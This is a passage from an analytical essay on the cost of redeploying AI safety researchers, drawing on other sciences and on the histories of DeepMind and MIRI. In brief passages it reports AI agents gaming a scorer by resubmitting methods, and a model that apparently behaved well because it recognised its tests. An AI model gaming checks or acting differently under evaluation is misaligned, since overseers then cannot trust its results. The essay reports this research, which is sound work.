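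One standard deviation is a small move. Myers describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys. She would need the fourfold increase to be as interested in testing a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV, even in the same species.

Much of this cost is specific to biomedicine, so turning an interpretability researcher into a treaty inspector may cost less. The applicants were established scientists, with an average of about 17 earlier papers as first or last author, and a single piece of their lab equipment could cost over $100,000. The physicist, by contrast, rents her computing power by the hour. The extra money also paid for research, and Myers found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the cost.

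Scientists also stay in a field for reasons other than equipment. In Physics Today's *the promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, the physicist Raizen says he found it hard to leave his old area because he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field". He managed it because an endowed chair gave him money to spend as he liked, his university backed him, and the new work needed no expensive equipment. He advises phasing out the old work slowly while adding the new. Few AI safety researchers have an endowed chair, and a fellow with twelve weeks to produce a result doesn't have time for a gradual change.

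Competition can also make people change fields. When the Soviet Union collapsed, nearly 10% of its mathematicians left the country, according to NBER's *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*. Many of them came to the United States, where some fields of mathematics received more of them than others. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received the most émigrés. They found that competition for problems and posts had a stronger effect than the chance to learn from the newcomers.

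So specialists in a subject as abstract as mathematics did change topics when they had a reason to, which counts against a strong version of premise 4. If interpretability became overcrowded, some people would probably leave without a funder's help. But they would go where there was room, which may not be where the field most needs them. The mathematicians also changed topics without having to leave mathematics.

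*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that the total output of American mathematicians already working in the field shrank after Soviet mathematicians arrived. The newcomers' work filled the gap, so American mathematics as a whole did not grow much. It is hard to say how much of the Americans' loss came from changing topics and how much from competing for a limited number of jobs and journal pages.

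### American physicists after the boom

The historian David Kaiser has traced what happened when the United States trained a generation of physicists largely for one scenario, a long technological contest with the Soviet Union. In 1951 Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission was already talking about stockpiling scientists. American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year before the Second World War, about 500 a year by the early 1950s, and about 1,500 by 1970.

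Part of this growth was based on unreliable forecasts. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, politicians repeated figures suggesting that it trained two or three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. They tended to leave out the caveats in the studies behind those figures. Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble.

The boom in physics ended around 1970, when the US government cut defence and research budgets and students protested against military work on campus. At the American Institute of Physics's placement meetings, where employers had once outnumbered applicants, 1,053 people competed for 53 jobs in 1971. The number of new physics doctorates then fell by more than a third within a decade.

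Kaiser also found that the boom changed what physicists learned. Lecturers with crowded classrooms set more calculations and dropped discussions of what quantum mechanics means, which are hard to grade. The discussions returned when enrolments fell. MATS favoured iterators over connectors for much the same reason that lecturers had favoured calculations.

Most of the surplus physicists found other work in engineering, computing and industry, and from the 1980s some priced options on Wall Street. They were hardly locked in as individuals, but physics lost much of what they had learned. AI safety could lose people in the same way. If the physicist left to improve a company's chatbot, the move would be very successful from her own point of view, but AI safety would lose her skills.

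A few who stayed close to physics took up questions that their training had skipped. Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* follows an informal group in Berkeley, several of them without secure jobs, who began meeting in 1975 to discuss these questions. One member, John Clauser, had run an early test of quantum entanglement and struggled to find an academic post, but he shared the Nobel Prize in 2022. Another, Nick Herbert, designed a scheme for sending signals faster than light. It was wrong, but in working out why, other physicists proved that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and quantum cryptography relies on that result. These cases are exceptions, and a funder could hardly have planned them, but they suggest that narrow training may leave useful questions unasked.

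The length of a doctorate made the bust worse. A student who started in 1965, when jobs were plentiful, finished around the time there were twenty applicants for each job. The physicist's path from bootcamp to the end of her extended fellowship takes less than two years, so a sudden fall in demand would catch fewer people during their training. Longer training for theorists would bring back some of this risk.

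### Short track records

Even beginners face some pivot penalty, although they have little expertise or reputation to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large research university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was applying in a different subject from their last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. That is about as much as a drop of 0.06 in grade average on a four-point scale.

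Pivoters who got in also took longer to finish. At any given time, the average pivoter was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a student who had stayed in the same subject, which probably adds months, not years, to a doctorate. Pivoters published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to produce exceptional work. This comparison may slightly overstate how well pivoters do, because a committee that is wary of outsiders will admit only the more convincing ones.

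Hill and colleagues also found the penalty among people in the first three years of their careers. Within one person's work, a complete pivot lowered the chance of a hit by 5.0 percentage points at that stage and by 3.1 after ten years or more. The difference between the two stages is within the margin of error. These estimates also cover only people with exactly five papers in the previous three years, which is a lot for a beginner and would exclude the physicist, who has one or two.

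Her position is closer to that of the doctoral applicants, who faced a modest admissions penalty for changing subjects. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject appeared to remove about three-quarters of that penalty, although this result was not statistically significant on the main measure. AI safety employers rely heavily on references, so a few months with a mentor in the new area could help her more than another course.

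The findings about established scientists apply better to the people who would supervise her. The technical side of AI safety grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate it would gain about 160 people in the following year, enough to staff a new area without moving anyone, as long as somebody could train them. But organisations are already short of senior researchers, and those who might lead a new area have the longest records, the closest ties to their present subject and the most to lose by leaving it. A fast-growing field can therefore redirect its beginners fairly easily and still fail to change direction because it lacks a few dozen mentors. If growth stopped, as it did for the physicists, the field would have to move people it already had.

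## What redeployment would cost in AI safety

AI safety researchers have already changed direction several times. Three of these moves are documented well enough to show roughly who moved and what it cost.

### From sparse autoencoders to applied interpretability

In 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team worked mostly on sparse autoencoders. Its two main goals, according to an early progress update, were to scale the autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team judged the autoencoders largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's internal activity from a few interpretable pieces. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year.

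Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who meant harm. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. A classifier that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

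They didn't think this result alone justified a change, but other groups had been disappointed too. In spring 2025 they stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders.

By December the team had a different approach, set out in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers pick a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of tests for it, apparently because the model could recognise the tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

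This was a small step, since the researchers kept their employer, their access to models and most of their colleagues. Six of the eight people who wrote up the autoencoder results also wrote the December piece. Google DeepMind names several skills that carried over, such as manipulating a model's internal activity and testing explanations of its behaviour when nobody knows the right answer. The autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The main loss was perhaps six months of slow progress in 2024, and better tests might have prevented much of it without a change of research topic.

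The loss could be larger if the old goal of fully reverse-engineering a model would have succeeded. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher worried that much of the field no longer even tries for deep understanding. Another, a longstanding sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for writing about the change because "most people pivot quietly". If so, the public cases are a biased sample, since people have less reason to write about a move that went badly.

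### From theory to policy at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a much larger move. In December 2020 its leaders wrote that the engineering-heavy research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and chose policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI said it had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

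The organisation had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and around 2003 it turned to making such AI safe. But this time it had recruited its staff largely for technical research, and a commenter on the announcement wondered whether they could do the new work.

MIRI mostly relied on people other than its existing researchers for its new work in communications and governance. MIRI (2024) describes spending that year hiring and training staff for new teams in both areas. In June 2024 it parted with the theorists on its Agent Foundations team. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

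A few people did move. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both led research at MIRI, wrote a bestselling book about the danger of superintelligence. They were two of roughly seven full-time communications staff by the end of 2025, according to MIRI (2025). By then the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. The main public results came about two years after the change of strategy and five years after the leaders gave up on the old research. MIRI spent much of that time deciding what to do, and retraining would not have made that faster.

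MIRI's own loss is harder to estimate. Its projected spending for 2024 was $5.6 million, in a year when one reader complained that its annual update contained hardly any achievements. A member of staff replied that much of the year had gone into "revving up". Some of the spending also supported technical research and advice to government bodies, but the total gives an idea of what a year of reorganisation costs a group of this size.

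The burden is clearer for the theorists. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reports that the decision, and then grant and job applications, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month after leaving, he had no job or grant, and he asked readers to support his work directly. Several people had advised him to continue roughly the same work.

He did, and in 2026 he and four others formed a new agent foundations team at an organisation called Resolution, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The field kept their expertise, although it went about two years without a comparable team for them. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. That is close to MIRI's reasoning, but the team is still doing theory. These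 specialists stayed with their subject after an institution lost faith in it, and it is hard to tell from outside whether this is lock-in or a sound use of rare skills.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, proposed a smaller move in a dissenting note to its strategy update. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards. This would have brought the theorists closer to policy without requiring them to become campaigners.

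### From game-playing agents to language models

Until about 2020, much alignment research assumed that powerful AI would come from reinforcement learning agents trained in simulated worlds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes this as the dominant approach in 2019, when leading researchers argued about whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models later replaced it as the dominant approach.

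Reward modelling was one important method that remained useful after the change. It trains a second model to predict which behaviour people prefer, and uses the predictions as the reward. The behaviour doesn't have to be a move in a game, so researchers could apply the method to a chatbot's answers. Krueger, who did early work on the method, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that research on current AI systems surged from 2020 because companies needed a way to make language models do what people asked.

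This was a medium-sized step. Researchers could still use the mathematics of reward and their experience training networks, but their knowledge of particular simulated worlds presumably lost most of its value. Nobody seems to have measured how long people took to adjust. There was also commercial demand for the new work, as there was for deep learning, so the move is weak evidence of how easily researchers would enter a subject that companies don't need.

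It isn't clear how many people moved. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the count of AI safety organisations used earlier, lists three reinforcement-learning safety groups, with 29 of roughly 620 technical FTEs. Some of these researchers now work on language models too. But the technical field doubled between 2022 and 2025, so much of the shift could have come from newcomers who had never studied anything else.

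### The price of retraining one person

A MATS fellowship is a reasonable model for retraining because it takes technical people from other subjects and gives them a mentor. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 cohort a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing power for twelve weeks. For extensions, MATS pays $7,680 a month plus $8,000 of computing, or $15,680 in all. With a six-month extension, the total is

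$19,200 + $24,000 + (6 × $15,680) = $137,280

The figure depends on how much computing the new work needs and how long the extension lasts. In its full announcement for the same winter cohort, MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 of computing a month, which would be $48,000 over three months instead of $24,000.

| Version | Stipend | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month extension, no computing | $65,280 | $0 | $65,280 |
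| Six-month extension, standard computing | $65,280 | $72,000 | $137,280 |
| The same, with up to $16,000 a month during the fellowship | $65,280 | $96,000 | $161,280 |
| Twelve-month extension, standard computing | $111,360 | $120,000 | $231,360 |

The first row would apply to someone learning to design treaty inspections, so a larger change of subject can cost less money than a smaller one. The computing figures are also budgets, which a fellow may not spend in full.

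None of these totals includes housing, meals, travel, offices, programme staff or mentors' time. If these bring the standard version to about $200,000 per person, which is a guess, retraining 100 people would cost $20 million. Experienced researchers would probably want more than a fellow's stipend, which is about $92,000 a year during an extension. Paying all 100 at a rate of $300,000 a year for the nine months instead would add about $16 million.

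The field would also lose the researchers' work while they retrained. One hundred people retraining for nine months is 75 person-years, about 12% of what the technical field does in a year. If the change in circumstances has halved the value of their old work, the loss is equivalent to 37.5 person-years at its former value. If they then produced three-quarters as much in their first two years as people who had trained for the new work from the start, they would fall another 50 person-years behind them.

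Adding the dollar value of the lost work to the cost of retraining would count some of the researchers' pay twice, unless the salaries their employers would save while they retrain are subtracted.

A cost of $20 million or even $36 million is large for this field but possible to fund. MIRI received a single $10 million gift in early 2026.

### Why mentors may run out first

MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort had about two fellows for each mentor. At that ratio, retraining 100 people at once would take 50 mentors who already understood the new subject.

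The field may have enough people to help researchers make a small change of specialty. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs were working on applied interpretability by the end of 2025. Someone who had spent 2024 on autoencoders would need little help from them to make the switch.

The September 2025 count included 13 FTEs working mainly on theory, and Resolution's team brings the number to perhaps 18. If eight of them each trained two people for nine months, and a quarter of those trainees then became mentors, the result would be four new mentors.

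| Nine-month round | Mentors | Trainees | Total trained by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 18 | 36 | 76 |
| 4 | 27 | 54 | 130 |

Training the first 100 would take three years, or more than five if no trainees became mentors. The three-year schedule is optimistic, because trainees would be teaching a difficult subject after nine months of learning it.

A funder with $20 million could spend only about $3 million in the first round. More money might persuade a ninth theorist to help, but it couldn't quickly create 42 more. The mentors would also have less time for their own research when the field most needed it. Under Gillen's plan, the team will hire more experienced researchers first and interns and junior researchers later, which is the order in which a small group has to grow.

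Mentors should be easier to find in policy, where far more people work. But a general policy researcher may know little about, say, detecting hidden computer chips, so suitable mentors could still be scarce. The shortage will tend to be worst for moves into subjects that few people have worked on, and those moves also need mentors most because the subject is unfamiliar to everyone else.

Group teaching could help. ARENA teaches 26 people together, and a similar course on theory could cover the basics without a personal mentor for each student. Judging research ideas is harder to teach in a group, and employers rely on mentors' references to tell whether a candidate can do it.

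### Changing direction through newcomers

A growing field doesn't have to move the people it already has. It can train its newcomers differently. If the field grows at a rate g and nobody leaves, the share of its staff who arrived in the last t years is

newcomer share = 1 − 1/(1 + g)^t

McAleese fitted a curve to the data since 2010 and found that the number of technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. At that rate, newcomers would make up 17% of the staff after one year, 32% after two and 44% after three. At the 26% a year implied by the doubling since 2022, they would be half the staff after three years.

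Because some people leave AI safety, newcomers become a larger share of its staff sooner. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished its program before 2026 now work in the field. If a tenth of existing staff left each year and the field still grew by 21% a year, newcomers would make up about 59% of its staff after three years.

These shares don't depend on the size of the field, which is useful because commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it might have missed many people.

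At 21% annual growth, a field of 620 FTEs would add about 480 in three years. It could therefore put 100 people into a new area by sending roughly one in five newcomers there. This would be less disruptive than moving existing staff, since newcomers need training anyway and would have little earlier work to abandon.

Newcomers don't change the field's mix of skills if they learn the same things as everyone else. Theorists are about 2% of the technical field. If 2% of newcomers become theorists, the share after three years is still 2%. If 10% do, it rises only to about 5.5%. Even if every newcomer went into theory, more than half of the field would still be doing something else.

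MATS would have to change whom it admits. When it scores applicants for the empirical track, it gives less credit for research experience far from the chosen stream. This makes sense when the stream is the one the field needs, but if the field needed treaty specialists, the same rule would favour people who knew how to run experiments. Mentors also choose the fellows, and they would need to recognise ability in a subject they might not know well. Employers would then need to hire people whose referees they had never heard of.

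Even quick decisions would take time to have an effect. Applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, 13 to 19 months before fellows with extensions will finish. If the surprise is that AI has started doing the experimental work, that delay may be too long.

Beginners are probably not in short supply. By one estimate, research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while growth of 21% implies about 130 new technical FTEs in a year. Some people take more than one fellowship, and some go into policy or into work that the count leaves out, but the gap is still very large. Most of these people will need a senior supervisor wherever they go, so redirecting them avoids much of the retraining but not the shortage of mentors.

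### Costs that have nothing to do with skill

The physicist could be perfectly able to do the new work and still have good reasons to stay where she is.

The researcher could lose pay by moving. If an AI company had given her shares worth $800,000 that vested evenly over four years, she would give up $400,000 by leaving after two, nearly three times the standard cost of retraining her. A nonprofit or government department is unlikely to match that.

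MIRI's newsletter relays a Vox report that OpenAI had threatened former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Executives later told them that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements behind this threat. While it lasted, the threat would have mattered most to people moving into policy or advocacy, where criticising AI companies can be part of the job.

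Visas can be just as restrictive. A fellow's visa may depend on her programme, and an employee's on her employer, so neither can stop work for nine months to study. Some government jobs are open only to citizens or require a security clearance, and a move into American policy may mean living in Washington.

Reputation also makes it harder to change subjects. A researcher known for good work in one subject has to persuade people in another to take her seriously, and the advice Demski received suggests that colleagues may discourage a specialist from trying. That advice may well be right for one person, but if everyone in a field receives it, the field as a whole keeps working on the same subjects.

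Funders who paid for one kind of work may not pay for another. MIRI didn't know how many supporters of its technical research would also pay for campaigning. It had time to find out because it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

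*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 62% of the money MIRI's fundraiser raised directly from donors came from people who had given before. Many old supporters therefore accepted MIRI's change of strategy. But MIRI didn't learn that the money would be there until 2026, more than two years after the change, and an organisation with six months of savings could not have waited that long.

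Researchers also become attached to their own methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a team that tested sparse autoencoders admits "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared each time the team compared the autoencoders with a strong simple method. Without those comparisons, a team might have gone on improving autoencoders for years and seen no reason to move to other work, even with money and mentors available.

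### A range for retraining time and later output

Retraining time and lost output both depend mainly on how different the new work is from the old. In the table below, output is what a redeployed researcher produces after retraining, as a share of what someone who trained for the new work from the start would produce. The ranges are judgements based on the cases here and the studies of other sciences.

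| Move | Example | Retraining | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A new method on the same kind of model | 0 to 3 months | 90% to 100% |
| Medium | A new kind of neural network, or danger from many interacting agents | 3 to 12 months | 75% to 95% |
| Large | Theory, policy or the design of institutions | 12 to 36 months | 50% to 80% |

The first row is based mostly on Google DeepMind's team, which had a new approach within nine months of dropping its old priority and did useful work throughout. The estimate for medium moves is based on a MATS fellowship with a short extension, which takes nine months and fits 80,000 Hours' experience with exceptional newcomers. The range for large moves is the least certain. MIRI took about two years to produce its main results in a new field, even though it could hire people who already had some of the skills.

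The output figures draw on the pivot penalty. The 40% drop in hit papers among scientists entering a new broad field suggests that people who move would produce something like 60% of their normal output of top work. Ordinary work probably suffers less, judging by doctoral students who changed subjects, but some people who attempt a large move will never become productive.

When nobody knows in advance what the change will be, a reasonable estimate is that a researcher would need 6 to 18 months of retraining and would then produce 60% to 90% as much as a specialist. The midpoints are a year and 75%. The physicist would probably be towards the favourable end because she has changed fields before and has a short record to leave behind. A senior researcher might learn just as fast but have far more to give up.

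Premise 4 therefore holds for large moves and for moving many people at once, but it is weak for one person making a small move. The ranges also leave out the wait for a mentor, which in the theory example would be 27 months for the last group.

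## How AI that does research changes the value of skills

Estimates of retraining costs hold only if there will be human work to retrain for. If AI takes over the experiments, the physicist loses much of her job even if the dominant scenario comes true in every detail. AI could also take over some of the jobs she might move to.

Technical skills lose value even without AI that does research. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers changed the skills they asked for. Graduates in technology-heavy subjects such as computer science start out well paid, but their pay advantage shrinks as what they learned becomes obsolete, and many move to occupations that change more slowly. An early version of the paper found that the extra pay from an applied science or engineering degree fell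 by more than half in the first ten years of work. Halving in ten years is a loss of about 7% a year, or 13% over the two years between the physicist's bootcamp and the end of her fellowship. Most people can keep up with that by learning on the job.

### Agents that fix measurable failures

AI research agents could make some skills obsolete much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents had to fix these problems in small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for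 about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

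On all ten problems, the agents' best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

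The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. With a week of feedback, the researchers might have done much better. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips, and a researcher cost $150 an hour, so a company could afford to have agents try many ideas that fail.

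In a second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents still had human help, since they had read the published literature, and 98% of their methods on sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on earlier work by human researchers. But adding an experienced person's idea to that help made no measurable difference.

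An earlier experiment gave a similar result on a less routine problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find a way to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

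In the main study, humans still picked the problems, chose the benchmarks and decided what counted as cheating. They needed to, because 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour: people decide how to measure a failure, agents search for promising fixes, and people refine what the agents find. The agents can't work on a failure until someone has learned to measure it.

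### How far judgement is safe

The physicist might hope to let AI run the experiments while she designs them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests these two skills separately, using eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. A human or an AI model designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same AI agent always writes and runs the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. A model that reached the same score with half the computing time got a 2.

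The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the speed at which leading models match experts on this measure has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also did about half as well when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 AI submissions they checked contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

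*TasteVal* gives everyone the problem, so it can't show who is better at choosing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these judgements. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost every model scored low enough that it could have been guessing.

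Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the differences between models may not be meaningful. Still, there is no sign of the rapid progress that models made in designing experiments.

*TASTE* compares models' judgements with researchers' opinions, and nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better research. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so both the researchers and the models were giving something close to a first impression. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the researchers' judgements when the two proposals answered different questions, so part of the gap may come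 from how the test presented the proposals.

Models are also worse at ordinary office work than their test scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

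People who can judge research results would still be useful even if AI produces nearly all of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging anything. Their work could still contain serious errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. At Arcadia Impact, a single automated run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers who read the logs often came away with the wrong impression. So people may be needed to judge results even if they aren't especially good at it.

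*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated experimenters could also do much of the work of testing and improving the methods people use to check AI research. Human judgement would be worth less the better they did this.

On this evidence, the physicist's ability to write and run a well-specified experiment would lose value first, followed by her ability to improve a score that someone else chose. Her ability to design a series of experiments for a fixed problem would lose value soon after. Knowing whether a result is real and which problem to work on should stay valuable longer, which fits employers' forecast that connectors will become more valuable. How much longer is unclear, because these skills are also the hardest to test.

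### What happens to the people who run experiments

Suppose the physicist spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week running experiments and the other 16 choosing them and judging the results. If AI ran the experiments, she could handle two and a half times as many projects, and an hour of her judgement would be worth more. But a team of ten people like her does 160 hours of choosing and judging a week, which is full-time work for four. Unless the team had the money and computing power to take on more projects, it would need only four people and would want to keep those with the best judgement.

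It isn't easy to tell who has good research taste. Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers in their study agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion was introduced and uncertain judgements were filtered out. MATS has tried to test for the skill directly, and its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. About 394 of some 600 empirical applicants in the last stage for summer 2026 took it, and the possible results included a label for people caught misusing AI.

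Newcomers should still learn to run experiments, because people probably learn to recognise a suspicious result by producing a few themselves. A young mathematician described a similar problem in a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. The mathematician's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed done. AI could now do them easily, but the project taught the mathematician how research works and provided a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. If AI safety teams give all such work to agents, they will save money, but in a few years they may have nobody who has learned to check the agents' work.

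Even if ARENA's graduates never had to write the code themselves again, its five-week bootcamp would still be worth taking to learn what good evidence looks like. It is less clear that a further year of running experiments quickly would be worth the time.

### Whether theory is a safer choice

Training theorists looks no safer for a funder who expects AI to take over experiments, given what AI achieved in mathematics and computer science in 2026. Brandenberger and colleagues list some of these results. An AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science followed in August, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

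In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. The result implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would solve it together around 2050.

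Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

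The survey was informal and spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also didn't measure how much less likely respondents were to stay, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has given up. On the other hand, nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their mood is unlikely to have improved since.

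Mathematics may be more exposed to automation than experiments, because a computer can check a proof in a formal language, whereas a person has to decide whether an experiment measured the right thing. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes how GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, the physicist's old subject, for less than $3 each. A world expert would typically need up to a day for each problem. So the physicist couldn't count on her old skills either, at least for problems that someone else has already stated precisely.

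Much of the theory in AI safety isn't like that. An AI system might prove that any model meeting a certain definition of honesty will never mislead its overseer. Somebody would still have to decide whether the definition captures honesty, and whether a neural network trained in the usual way could meet it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people don't yet understand. A mathematician can rely on the theorem anyway, but a safety team that didn't understand its own proof might overlook an assumption that was false for the model it was about to release.

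Brandenberger and colleagues use the term "proof digestion" for everything that happens between a computer checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply. One of their respondents thought that mathematicians' work was shifting from solving problems to explaining the solutions. In AI safety, explaining a proof and connecting it to real systems would require knowing both mathematics and neural networks. The physicist might be well suited to this if she hadn't let her mathematics lapse.

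AI also removes one of the main objections to theory, that it takes too long. If a few theorists can ask the right questions and have AI prove the answers, a programme that once needed twenty years might produce something useful in two. This is a reason to want more people who can turn a vague worry about AI into precise mathematics, but not a reason to train a hundred people to prove theorems.

Such people may also be easier to recruit. If many young mathematicians leave universities, some will look for work where their training still matters. One survey respondent was already considering AI safety. A funder who waited could then hire people whose years of mathematical training someone else had paid for. They would still need to learn about AI, with very few theorists to teach them.

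### Whether AI makes it cheaper to change field

The same systems that make the physicist's skills less valuable could help her learn new ones. The physics problems that Tabarrok describes would take experts in neighbouring specialties much longer than a day. If one of those experts can get the answer for $3, the specialist loses much of her technical advantage.

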